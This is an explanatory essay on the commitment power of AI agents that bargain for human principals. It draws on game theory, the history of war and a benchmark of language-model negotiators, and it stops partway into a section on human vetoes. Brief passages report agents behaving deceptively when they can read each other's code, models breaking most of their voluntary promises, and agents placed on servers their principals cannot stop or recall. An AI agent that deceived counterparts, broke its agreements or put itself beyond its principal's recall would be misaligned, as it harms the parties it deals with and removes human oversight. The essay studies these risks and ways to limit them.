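# Limiting the commitment power of AI agents that act for human principals

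## What commitment power is and what an AI agent adds to it

Commitment power is a negotiator's ability to bind itself now to an action that it may later prefer not to take. Economists and political scientists have studied it in people, firms and states since the 1950s, in settings from house sales to nuclear deterrence. It now matters for software too. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes AI systems that buy services, exchange information and delegate work on behalf of people or other systems. Somebody has to decide how firmly such a system may bind itself and who may release it from its commitments.

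In this setting, an AI agent is a system that negotiates or acts for someone else, called its principal, who may be a person, a firm or a state. The counterpart is whoever the agent deals with, human or machine. Bystanders take no part in the talks but suffer if the talks fail or if one side carries out a threat, as passengers do in a rail strike.

### How giving up options can strengthen a bargainer

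The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of commitment power in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In the book's second chapter, first published as *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quoted that sentence and said he thought of it as "the idea of commitment".

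His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but saying so won't persuade the seller, because both know he would pay more rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would now gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. Once the buyer shows him the bet, the seller will accept $16,000 unless he is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

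The buyer has won by making it worse for himself to pay more than $16,000. He has made a commitment, which means binding oneself now to an action one might later prefer not to take. A commitment is credible when the counterpart believes it because the party will in fact be bound or willing to act. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups the ways to make a commitment credible into reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. The buyer's bet changes his future payoffs, while a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop reduces his freedom of action.

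A conditional threat is a commitment to harm the counterpart unless it complies, through an act one would not otherwise choose. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, while one who says he will call the police is giving what Schelling calls a "warning", because he would call them anyway. The line is often harder to draw than in this example. Whether a threat works depends on whether the target prefers complying to the threatened outcome and believes that outcome will otherwise follow. Schelling and Slantchev both reject the common belief that a threat must also hurt its target more than it hurts the one who makes it.

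A promise is a commitment to benefit the counterpart, or to refrain from harming it, usually in return for something. It takes the same commitment power as a threat. Schelling points out that law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right is useful because nobody lends money to a firm that cannot be sued. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly keep quiet afterwards, but however hard they search, they may find no way to make the prisoner's silence binding.

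Threats and promises differ in who can waive them. The person who receives a promise can enforce it or waive it. A threat would be useless if its target could cancel it, so the party making it must commit to it through a contract with a third party or through its own reputation. Some threats also work only when combined with a promise. Schelling observes that a threat of relentless pursuit will not bring spies out of hiding unless it comes with a promise of immunity.

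### Two firms and a gain of 100

In a simple example, two firms can jointly gain 100 if their AI agents agree on how to divide it. Each agent either stays flexible or commits to demanding 70. A flexible agent seeks an even split but will take less if the alternative is nothing. If both agents commit, their demands add up to 140, so they cannot agree, and bystanders lose 50 as a result.

| | Firm B's agent stays flexible | Firm B's agent commits to 70 |
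|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's agent stays flexible** | A 50, B 50, bystanders 0 | A 30, B 70, bystanders 0 |
| **Firm A's agent commits to 70** | A 70, B 30, bystanders 0 | A 0, B 0, bystanders −50 |

If the other side is flexible, a firm gets 70 by committing and 50 by staying flexible. If the other side has committed, the firm gets 0 by committing and 30 by staying flexible. Each firm therefore wants its own agent to be the one that commits, and wants the other firm to know this in time to stay flexible. How often both agents commit (the bottom right cell) depends on what each side expects of the other. When both commit, the total falls from 100 to −50, and a third of that drop falls on people whose losses neither firm has any reason to consider.

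Schelling described a closely related game in 1956. In it, the player who binds himself first gets the one he prefers of two possible agreements. If both players bind themselves by mistake, they end up in a stalemate that neither wanted.

### The four parts of commitment power

Designers of an AI agent need a more specific question than whether it can commit. Near the end of his analysis, Schelling describes a commitment as a selective reduction of one's own payoffs, carried out "visibly and irreversibly". Elsewhere he lists the speed of commitment among the differences between players that make threats worth studying. Together these give four parts of commitment power: selective payoff reduction, visibility, irreversibility and speed.

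*Scope* is the range of policies an agent can adopt, including conditional ones. An agent that can only quote a fixed price has little scope, while one that can adopt the rule "70 if you give way, 50 if you are as firm as I am" has much more.

*Irrevocability* concerns who can undo the commitment, and at what cost. Suppose firm A's agent has committed to 70 and firm B's agent holds out for an even split. If firm A can drop the demand at no cost, it will, because 50 is better than 0, and firm B's agent can work this out beforehand. If dropping the demand costs firm A 20, it still gives way and keeps 30. The demand holds against a counterpart that insists on half only if dropping it costs more than 50. Irrevocability is therefore a matter of degree, and modern theory treats it that way. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models commitment as coming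 from the cost of making concessions. The outcome is either immediate agreement or a delay in which incompatible demands end in costly concessions.

The cost may also be smaller than it looks. Schelling notes that the seller in the house sale can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. If everyone who can waive a commitment can join the talks, the outcome is as open as it was before the commitment was made.

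*Visibility* is whether the counterpart can check the commitment in time to act on it. A buyer who binds himself in secret gives up flexibility and gains nothing. In the example, if firm B's agent cannot verify the commitment to demand 70, the demand has no more force than an opening bid. Firm B's agent may then hold out against it and leave both firms with 0.

*Speed* is how quickly the commitment takes hold. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. When people bargain face to face, the first to say them wins. If they bargain by letter and the words bind on signing, two letters can cross in the post and leave both writers tied to incompatible demands. An agent's speed in binding itself therefore matters relative to how fast the news travels.

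Each of the main proposals for limiting AI agents changes one or two of these parts.

| Design option | Part it changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human veto over deals or over their execution | Irrevocability, speed | Down |
| Mandate that the principal can revoke | Irrevocability, speed | Down |
| Ban on conditional threats | Scope | Down |
| Transparency | Visibility | Up |

A veto slows an agent because nothing is final until a person has looked at it. A mandate is the authority that a principal gives its agent, with its limits and expiry. A revocable mandate has a similar effect to a veto, since the counterpart cannot rely on the deal while the principal may still withdraw that authority. Transparency is the only one of the four that adds to commitment power.

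Some limits on an agent increase its commitment power. Schelling's buyer might be a representative whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and no more, and cannot meet again for several months. His offer is final because he has so little authority. A firm that caps what its AI agent may concede, and leaves nobody on call to raise the cap, gives the agent commitment power in the same way. Limits reduce commitment power when they leave someone able to accept a worse deal or call a halt.

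### How an AI agent could bind itself

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. They have many devices for doing so, but most are ambiguous, unreliable or only occasionally available. AI agents might change that, but Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* reviews the candidate mechanisms for advanced AI systems and finds potentially serious drawbacks in each.

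**Inspectable code or weights.** A program can let a counterpart read how it will decide, which a person cannot do. Game theorists have studied since 2004 what happens when players submit programs that read each other before they act. This greatly widens the range of possible commitments, because a commitment can depend on how the other program decides. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two disagree. Two copies of this program split evenly, because neither can prove that the other would yield. The program takes everything from a counterpart that always yields, but still ends up fighting one that rigidly demands 70 percent.

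Today's agents, however, run on large neural networks, and nobody can read a network's weights the way they can read code. Leskelä doubts that interpretability research (the attempt to explain what goes on inside such networks) will solve this problem by itself, because understanding why a system made a past decision is not enough to verify what it will do in a particular negotiation. An agent could also arrange something in its surroundings before making itself transparent. Readable code has problems too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes programs that cooperate once they can prove the other will reciprocate, but it also reports that such proofs are fragile and that outcomes can be unstable under full transparency. In experiments it reviews, language-model agents that could read each other's programs behaved deceptively as well as cooperatively.

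A counterpart may also worry that the code it inspected is no longer the code that runs. Secure hardware partly addresses this. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running inside, a process called remote attestation. The paper cites a slowdown of at most 7 per cent on recent Nvidia chips, so whole language models can run this way. However, researchers have broken into such environments by watching timing and memory use. The proof also identifies the model without showing how it will behave. A counterpart can learn that it faces the same model that an auditor examined last month, but not whether the auditor understood that model.

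Schlegel and Sun describe another kind of commitment, the commitment to forget, which has no good human equivalent. Schelling wrote in 1960 that no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something. An agent in sealed hardware may be able to, if the hardware verifiably deletes what the agent has learned. A seller could then let a buyer's agent inspect a secret before the buyer pays for it. An agent that has credibly forgotten earlier offers also cannot keep up a threat that depends on its reputation for holding out.

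**Auditable sub-agents.** If the whole system is too complicated to check, a principal might send a simpler agent. Firms already do this when they delegate to a manager whose only job is to keep the company in the market. Rivals know that such a manager will react to threats differently from an owner who cares about profit. An AI developer could train a small agent for a single negotiation and let the counterpart watch the training. DiGiovanni mentions partial versions of this. In one, an agent hands its later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, which is a goal added to draw threats away from what the principal values. In another, a developer writes norms of impartial bargaining into a model specification, a published document on how its models should behave, which others can audit.

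Leskelä questions whether bargaining can be cleanly separated from the rest of a capable system. The large, opaque system will presumably still have to carry out what the bargaining sub-agent agreed to, and it may use even a trustworthy sub-agent deceptively.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that automatically moves money or other assets once its conditions are met. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists smart contracts among the devices that would let agents make enforceable promises. It also lists cancellation periods for high-value deals, with the caveat that these work only at human speed. Two agents could sign and execute a contract, and others could act on it, before anyone at either firm has looked at it.

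Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a smart contract binds only what happens on the blockchain, while most agreements concern things outside it, such as bookings, documents and deliveries. They propose putting the agent inside a sealed program called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the agreed terms. The Airlock runs the action only if the proof is valid, whether the agent is honest, confused or hijacked. In their worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The terms cap spending at 2,000 euros, allow only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allow the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission, but fails because no proof exists that the booking keeps to the terms. Once the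 nights are booked and the visa is granted, the agent proves this too, and the Airlock releases 300 euros to the agency without asking the family.

The proof checker, the Airlock's software, and above all the description of what each tool does in the world must still be correct. If the contract itself is wrong, the Airlock will enforce the mistake. The construction so far covers one agent under one contract.

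A principal can also use the design to bind its own agent. Firm A, for example, could presumably forbid its agent to sign any deal worth less than 70 and let firm B verify the restriction. But this would bind only the agent, not the firm. If firm B refuses, firm A can send a different agent or a vice-president to sign for less. The house buyer had the same problem. Firm A, which owns the software, can be persuaded to change its mind, as the third person could in that example.

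**Delegation without recall.** The principal can deal with that problem by giving up its power to recall the agent. Schelling describes a messenger sent so far away that new instructions cannot reach him in time, and in the 1960 book he extends the idea to giving a decision to someone whose resolve nobody doubts, such as a military commander of known temper. An AI agent could fill this role more consistently than any commander, and could run on servers that its principal cannot stop.

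Leskelä cites the nearest precedent, the nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built to guarantee retaliation on sensor input with minimal human intervention. Soviet leaders hardly mentioned these systems to outsiders, so the systems lost most of their deterrent value. Automated warning systems in general have also led to mistaken near-launches over things like the weather, and a device that can't be recalled will carry out its threat even when triggered by an error. It is also hard to prove that a device can't be recalled. Firm A would have to convince firm B that it kept no copy of the keys and no hidden off switch, and firm A has a strong incentive to keep one.

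Two further mechanisms rely on other parties. A much more capable system could act as arbitrator and vouch for each side's intentions, but Leskelä suspects that running it could cost more than the resulting deals are worth. Greater capability may also not be enough, since she notes that biologists still cannot explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does. Reputation works among agents as it does among people and has the same weakness, because an agent that plans far ahead will be honest while the stakes are low even if it intends to cheat when they are high.

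Leskelä also suggests that threats and promises may need different mechanisms. Most ways to verify an agent take some work from the counterpart, who must study the code, check the hardware or agree on an arbitrator. A counterpart will do that work to secure a promise, but it has much less reason to do it to make a threat against itself credible. Similarly, a kidnapper can hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Crude automatic devices don't need the counterpart's work, but they are much better suited to destruction than to complicated trades.

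This hopeful argument seems right about extortion, but it applies less well to the demand for 70. If a firm publishes a simple, checkable floor for its agent, the counterpart only has to read it, and a counterpart that declines to read it may end up with 0. DiGiovanni does think that an agent might deliberately cut itself off from information to show a rival that early commitments will not influence it, and he adds that the rival might be trying to do the same.

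## How commitment power causes conflict and how it prevents it

In the example of the two firms, everyone loses only when both agents commit to 70. This requires four conditions: fixed demands bring better results than flexible ones, both sides can make them, each side commits before seeing what the other has done, and neither can withdraw once the demands turn out to clash. The case for limiting AI agents is that software makes all four conditions more common. A limit can prevent the clash by removing any one of them.

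A firm demand already benefits the side that makes it in the example, because a flexible counterpart would rather take 30 than nothing. Firm demands don't reduce the total as long as only one side can make them. Schelling's commitment devices were hard to obtain, so often only one side had one, but any device that ships as a feature of an AI agent will be available to both.

Two agents can commit without knowing about each other's commitments if they act at the same moment or if news of a commitment arrives late. If the demands are in a smart contract or on a server that nobody can switch off, neither firm can drop its demand afterwards, and both still get 0.

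### When neither agent sees the other's choice

Suppose the two agents choose at the same moment, and let p be the probability that firm B's agent commits. Firm A can then expect:

- 70(1 − p) if its agent commits, because it gets 70 from a flexible counterpart and nothing from a committed one
- 50(1 − p) + 30p if its agent stays flexible

Committing and staying flexible have equal expected payoffs when 70 − 70p = 50 − 20p, which gives p = 0.4. Committing is better when p is below that value and worse when p is above it. Firm B faces the same calculation, so if each agent commits with probability 0.4, neither firm can gain by changing what its own agent does. Game theorists call this the symmetric equilibrium.

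Both agents then stay flexible 36 per cent of the time, exactly one commits 48 per cent of the time, and both commit 16 per cent of the time. Each firm expects 42, compared with 50 if neither agent could commit. Bystanders expect to lose 8, which is 16 per cent of 50.

The game has two other equilibria. In each, one agent always commits and the other always gives way, so they never clash. But the firms would need a way to settle which of them gets the 70. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, also models rival commitments as a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It suggests that players who can't tell which equilibrium they are in may reasonably expect the value of the mixed equilibrium, which here is 42.

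If the agents can commit to a demand of d, the same calculation gives p = (d − 50)/50, so p rises from 0 when d is 50 to 1 when d is 100.

| Committed demand | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a clash | Each firm expects | Bystanders expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 4% | 48 | −2 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 16% | 42 | −8 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 36% | 32 | −18 |
| 90 | 0.8 | 64% | 18 | −32 |

A larger demand leaves less for the side that gives way, so that side becomes more willing to risk conflict instead. Limiting how much agents may commit to demanding would therefore do a lot to prevent conflict, even if they could still commit as firmly and as fast as they liked.

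The agents do not take the bystanders' loss of 50 into account, so they would still commit 40 per cent of the time if it doubled. If the two firms each had to pay 25 to cover the original loss, each agent would commit about 27 per cent of the time and they would clash in about 7 per cent of negotiations. Each firm would then expect about 45, which is more than it expects when it does not have to pay, because the prospect of paying makes both sides commit less often.

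### Crawford's theory of disagreement

A negotiator often doesn't know how firm a commitment is until someone tests it. In 2011 the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government publicly made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, and neither could be sure which side the public would support. Hazare drew enormous support and would have lost his credibility with those supporters by backing down. The government had less to lose and backed down.

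The economist Vincent Crawford published the first formal theory of such cases in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011), the source of the Hazare example, restates it in a simpler form. Two sides bargain over a pie of size 1 and announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands fit within the pie, each side gets what it asked for plus half of anything left over. Otherwise, each side privately learns its penalty for backing down, which is larger than the whole pie with probability q and zero otherwise. Each side then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing.

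For every q between 0 and 1, Dutta finds an equilibrium in which both sides demand a share of (1 + q)/2. Each side sticks to its demand if backing down carries a large penalty, which happens with probability q, and gives way if it carries none. Both sides therefore stick, and end in deadlock, with probability q². If q is 0.4, each side demands 0.7, deadlock follows 16 per cent of the time, and each side's expected share is 0.42.

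These are the same numbers as for the two firms, but the 0.4 is now the chance that an attempt to commit holds, whereas for the firms it was the chance that each agent chose to commit. In Crawford's setting both sides always try to commit. Neither side wants to retreat beforehand by asking for only 0.3, since it would then get 0.3, which is less than 0.42.

Dutta also shows that if q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of deadlock. Suppose q is 0.4 and both sides are about to settle on an even split. A side that demands much more than half will get it 24 per cent of the time, because its own commitment holds and the other side's does not. It loses everything 16 per cent of the time, because both commitments hold. In the remaining 60 per cent, its own commitment fails and it can back down without penalty. With these odds, one side will always be tempted to demand more than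 half.

A limit that makes an agent's commitments less reliable without ruling them out makes deadlock rarer, since at q = 0.1 both commitments hold in only 1 negotiation in 100. But it doesn't remove the incentive to attempt a commitment, and it reduces what an agent loses when the attempt fails.

Crawford's result depends on backing down being either free or ruinous. Dutta also studies costs that can take any value in between and that both sides learn almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. If both sides face the same cost, deadlock disappears as long as neither picks its demand at random. A side that demands more leaves less for the other, which makes the other less willing to concede. So if their demands would clash, each side does better by asking for slightly less than the other, and this pushes the demands down until they are compatible. Dutta's 2024 model similarly predicts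 immediate agreement between "familiar bargainers".

In a third model, by Ellingsen and Miettinen, the chance that a commitment holds is fixed, whatever the two sides demand. Dutta reports that both sides then demand everything. So the models differ mainly in whether a greedy demand makes the other side less likely to back down. It does if the counterpart's principal weighs the offer against the penalty for backing down, as a manager would, but not if the counterpart's agent runs code that nobody can override. By this reasoning, locks like this are more dangerous than penalties for backing down, even when the two look equally firm from outside.

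### Commitment races

In the cases so far, the agents understood the game but could not see each other's moves. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes a worse case, in which agents commit before they have thought much about the game. His agents choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Others will adjust to such an agent's commitment once they learn of it, so each agent hurries to commit first, before the others have finished studying it.

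In his main example, two artificial general intelligences (AI systems with abilities at least roughly as broad as a human's) think about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards of fairness. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When two firms divide 100 and value it equally, both solutions give an even split. If firm B has no use for more than 50, the Nash solution still gives 50 to each. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives firm A about 67 and firm B about 33, because firm A could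 gain up to 100 and firm B only up to 50. If firm A's agent has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and firm B's agent to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

People in laboratory experiments fail to agree in a similar way. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and his collaborators in which pairs of people divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of a prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. The players could send messages and make binding proposals until a deadline, after which both got nothing. They had no special commitment device beyond the deadline, yet between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree, depending on the conditions. Failure was most common when the players weren't sure what the other knew,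 or when they knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness. For example, they could split the tickets evenly, or they could equalise expected winnings by giving 80 tickets to the player with the $5 prize.

Kokotajlo argues that an agent clever enough to rewrite itself could still make a dangerous commitment, because working out a better one takes time. Each agent does better by committing before the others, even though all of them would do better if everyone learned more first.

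Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why this may not hold for AI systems. An AI system might make a lifelong vow just by changing its code, which people can't do. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people, and some may have less reason to care about their reputation. And people do fight, especially where nobody is in charge.

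Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", although he later said that the post had stood the test of time. His argument is weakest for routine business. He grants that when the stakes are low, even a pure consequentialist will refuse a bully if giving in would invite more bullying. An agent that buys supplies from thousands of sellers faces that situation every day. The commitment race is more worrying in single, very high-stakes negotiations, such as those between states.

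Competition between AI products could have a similar effect even if no agent reasons about races. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, argues that the most successful assistants would be those that commit fastest and hardest. If customers choose assistants by results, developers will supply more of these.

The two firms' numbers support this up to a point. Suppose some agents in a market always commit, the rest stay flexible, and nobody can tell which is which. A committed agent earns more than a flexible one if fewer than 40 per cent of the agents it meets are committed, and less if more than 40 per cent are. The market therefore settles where 40 per cent of agents commit and 16 per cent of negotiations fail, even if no developer planned it. Developers would then stop competing to build the "hardest" agent, but they would keep competing to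 build the "fastest", because an agent that can always show its commitment before the counterpart has made one gets 70 every time.

### How the inability to promise can cause a war

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who understand this still go to war. One of his answers is that states sometimes can't make a promise that the other side has reason to believe.

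Fearon's main case is a shift in power. Suppose states A and B divide something worth 1 every year, forever. Each values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, which makes the whole stream worth 10 today. State A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but it is growing stronger and would have a 70 per cent chance from next year on. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. This example uses illustrative numbers but follows Fearon's reasoning.

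1. Next year, state B could expect 2 from fighting (30 per cent of 10, minus 1). State A can therefore demand 80 per cent of the yearly value. The remaining 20 per cent is worth 2 to state B, which just accepts.
2. This year, state B can expect 6 from fighting (70 per cent of 10, minus 1).
3. If state B keeps the peace, the most state A can offer is to let it have everything this year. State B would get 1 now and 20 per cent a year afterwards, which is worth 2.8 in total.
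4. State B attacks, because 6 is more than 2.8.

The war leaves state A with 2 and state B with 6. If state A could promise never to take more than 30 per cent, it would have 3 and state B would have 7. Both would be better off, so state A would gladly make the promise. But state B knows that next year state A will be able to take 80 per cent and will do so.

Roughly, state B attacks if its coming decline is large compared with its cost of war. Fearon's general condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are state A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next year relative to this year, and c_B is state B's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01, so the condition holds.

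Neither side has made a mistake or misjudged the other. State B, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept", even though it doesn't expect state A to attack it later.

A credible *threat* would also prevent this war. If state B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept 20 per cent, state A would gain no leverage from its growth, and state B would have no reason to attack now. So banning threats does not always make war less likely.

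Fearon finds traces of this in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wished to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but he calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks the shift in power made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it didn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

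Fearon (1995) illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, and repeated dealings don't help because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains conflicts over first-strike advantages, shifts in power, and things that affect future power.

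Leaders also struggle to make true warnings believable. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give it even if it was bluffing. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon shows that if a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the content of the announcement does not affect the other side's demand. States can make themselves believed by mobilising troops or staking their reputation, but these steps carry a real risk of starting the war. With more commitment power, Russia could have given a clearer warning, but it would also have found it harder to back out.

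All this assumes that no third party can enforce a deal. Two firms in the same country can go to court, so Fearon's problem applies less to them. It applies more to agents that act for states, to deals across borders, and to agents that nobody can find afterwards. In a commercial version, the two firms can earn their 100 only if firm B first hands over its customer data. Once firm A has the data, it needs firm B much less. If firm A's agent can't commit to a price in advance, firm B keeps its data and the firms don't earn the 100.

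### A program that cooperates with its own copy

AI agents may be able to solve this problem in a way that states cannot, because a program can read its counterpart's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does.

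Suppose two firms have made a deal that each could secretly break. If both keep it, each gets 50. If only one breaks it, that firm gets 70 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 20. They will deal only once, so neither can punish the other later. Ordinary game theory predicts that both will cheat, because a firm gets more by cheating whether the other keeps the deal (70 instead of 50) or breaks it (20 instead of 0).

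Now each firm submits a program instead of choosing directly. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives Tennenholtz's program in pseudocode, which comes to this:

```
compare the counterpart's code with my own code
if they are identical, keep the deal
otherwise, break it
```

If both firms submit this program, each copy finds that the two texts are identical and keeps the deal, so each firm gets 50. If firm B submits any other program, firm A's program finds a difference and cheats, and firm B can get at most 20, by cheating too. The same is true for firm A, so neither firm can gain by switching. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*.

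The program works because its commitment is conditional and the other side can read it. A program that always kept the deal would be just as binding, but firm B would exploit it and take 70. The program also contains no threat, because firm A would break the deal in a game like this even without the program. Firm A has bound itself only to keep the deal with a counterpart that does the same. That is a promise, so a ban on conditional threats would not cover this program.

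Cooperation that depends on matching program texts is very brittle, however. If one firm's programmer adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both firms cheat. Agents from two different developers would never match at all. The firms could also settle on the bad outcome, since two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium. The Effective Altruism Foundation adds that a machine may not do what its program outputs. In its example, reading a robot's code doesn't prove that the robot will press the right button.

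The same idea applies to the fight over 70. The Foundation suggests that an agent could commit to its threat only if the counterpart refuses a particular split. Both sides should prefer this to the original game if the split gives each more than it could expect from that game. For the two firms, any split that leaves each with between 42 and 58 would do. The Foundation admits that this also fails if the agents disagree about the right split. Kokotajlo's two systems would disagree in this way because they have different standards of fairness. The Foundation therefore proposes that agents might commit to a bargaining procedure instead of a take-it-or-leave-it number.

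### Language models that negotiate their own contracts

Program equilibrium is a theorem about short programs, whereas *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use binding agreements in practice. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a board game for two agents on a grid of 16 squares. Both agents start in one corner and try to reach the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. One agent has red chips and the other has blue, and each also has two green chips, so many routes require the other agent's help. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't gets nothing. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own score.

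In the main version of the game, an agent can promise to pay for some of the other agent's later moves and then break that promise. Wyse and colleagues ran this version without contracts and then with three kinds of contract, which the agents could negotiate before the first move. In a *trading contract*, the agents agree who will pay for which squares, and software makes the payments automatically. A *plain-language contract* covers the same kind of promise, but another AI model reads the negotiation afterwards and judges whether each move falls under the contract. In a *points contract*, the agents agree to share some of the points they get for finishing.

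Six models from 2025 played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. On 20 boards both agents could reach the goal alone, on 20 neither could, and on 40 only one could. The table shows averages over all six models.

| | No contract | Trading contract | Points contract | Plain-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best possible joint score | 77% | 89% | 78% | 75% |
| Games in which both agents finish | 60% | 79% | 62% | 57% |
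| Voluntary promises broken | 32% | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| Negotiations that end in a contract | – | 80% | 92% | 87% |

In the main version, the trading contract raised the share of games in which both agents finish from 60 to 79 per cent. Agents broke their voluntary promises about as often as before, but they needed fewer of them because the software now carried out part of the deal. In another version, agents swap chips on the spot, so there is no later promise to break. There the contract raised the share only from 65 to 71 per cent, as one would expect if it helps mainly by making promises credible.

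The models varied widely around this average. With a trading contract, the share of games in which both agents finished rose from 43 to 76 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 26 to 68 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models. That Qwen model had broken 94 per cent of its voluntary promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two Llama models, which already did well without contracts, barely changed. Binding agreements seem to matter most for agents that cooperate poorly without them.

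Plain-language contracts made both agents less likely to finish on boards where each needed the other. Both finished in 46 per cent of those games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract and 79 per cent with a trading contract. The judge made only 3 mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, so its errors do not explain the result. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly fewer than the agents needed. But agents with a plain-language contract proposed half as many further deals, apparently because they thought the contract was enough. A binding agreement that covers only part of what the parties need can therefore leave them worse off than no agreement.

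On boards where only one agent needed help, the trading contract raised the weaker agent's score by 68 per cent on average and did not significantly change the stronger agent's score. This suggests that these models don't seize every advantage. Points contracts produced much harder bargains. In 39 per cent of them on these boards, only one agent got any points from the other. The stronger agent did especially well with take-it-or-leave-it offers, averaging a net gain of 7.4 points. The agent that spoke first got about 60 per cent of the points that changed hands, even when neither agent was in a stronger position. So these models already gain something from firmness and speed, although they often fail to use them.

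The study is limited because Wyse and colleagues used small boards, paired each model only with itself, and ran most models once per board. More importantly for the question of limiting commitment power, no agent in CT-Bench could bind itself without the other side's consent, and contracts could only arrange payments or transfers of points. The experiment is good evidence about promises, but it didn't test what the same models would do if they could lock in a demand for 70.

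### What a limit has to leave in place

In these examples, the commitments that led to a clash were made by one agent alone and kept whatever the other side had done. Those that led to agreement either had the other side's consent, as in CT-Bench, or depended on its restraint, as in Tennenholtz's program. Fearon's declining state doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since a threat it made alone could have kept the peace. Still, the pattern gives designers a more precise target than commitment power as a whole.

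The example of the two firms makes a total ban look better than it is. If neither agent can commit, both stay flexible and each firm gets 50, which is more than the 42 each expects when both can commit. But this assumes that the firms will keep to the even split once they have agreed on it, which is itself a commitment. If one firm has to deliver first and nothing binds the other to pay, the first firm won't deliver and both get 0, just as they do when their demands clash. Removing all of an agent's commitment power would prevent clashing demands for 70, but it would also leave the agent unable to make a reliable deal for 50.

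## Human veto over binding commitments

Giving a person a veto is one way to let an agent make a reliable deal for 50 without letting it lock in a demand for 70. Firm A's agent may first bind itself to a demand, then reach a deal with firm B's agent, and later have to pay, deliver or impose a penalty. A manager at firm A could step in at any of these points, and people use "human veto" for all of them.

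| Veto | What the manager can stop | Effect on firm A's bargaining strength |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment veto | The agent binding itself | Down if rivals bind themselves faster, otherwise small |
| Ratification veto | A deal that the agent has negotiated | Up if firm B knows that she is hard to please |
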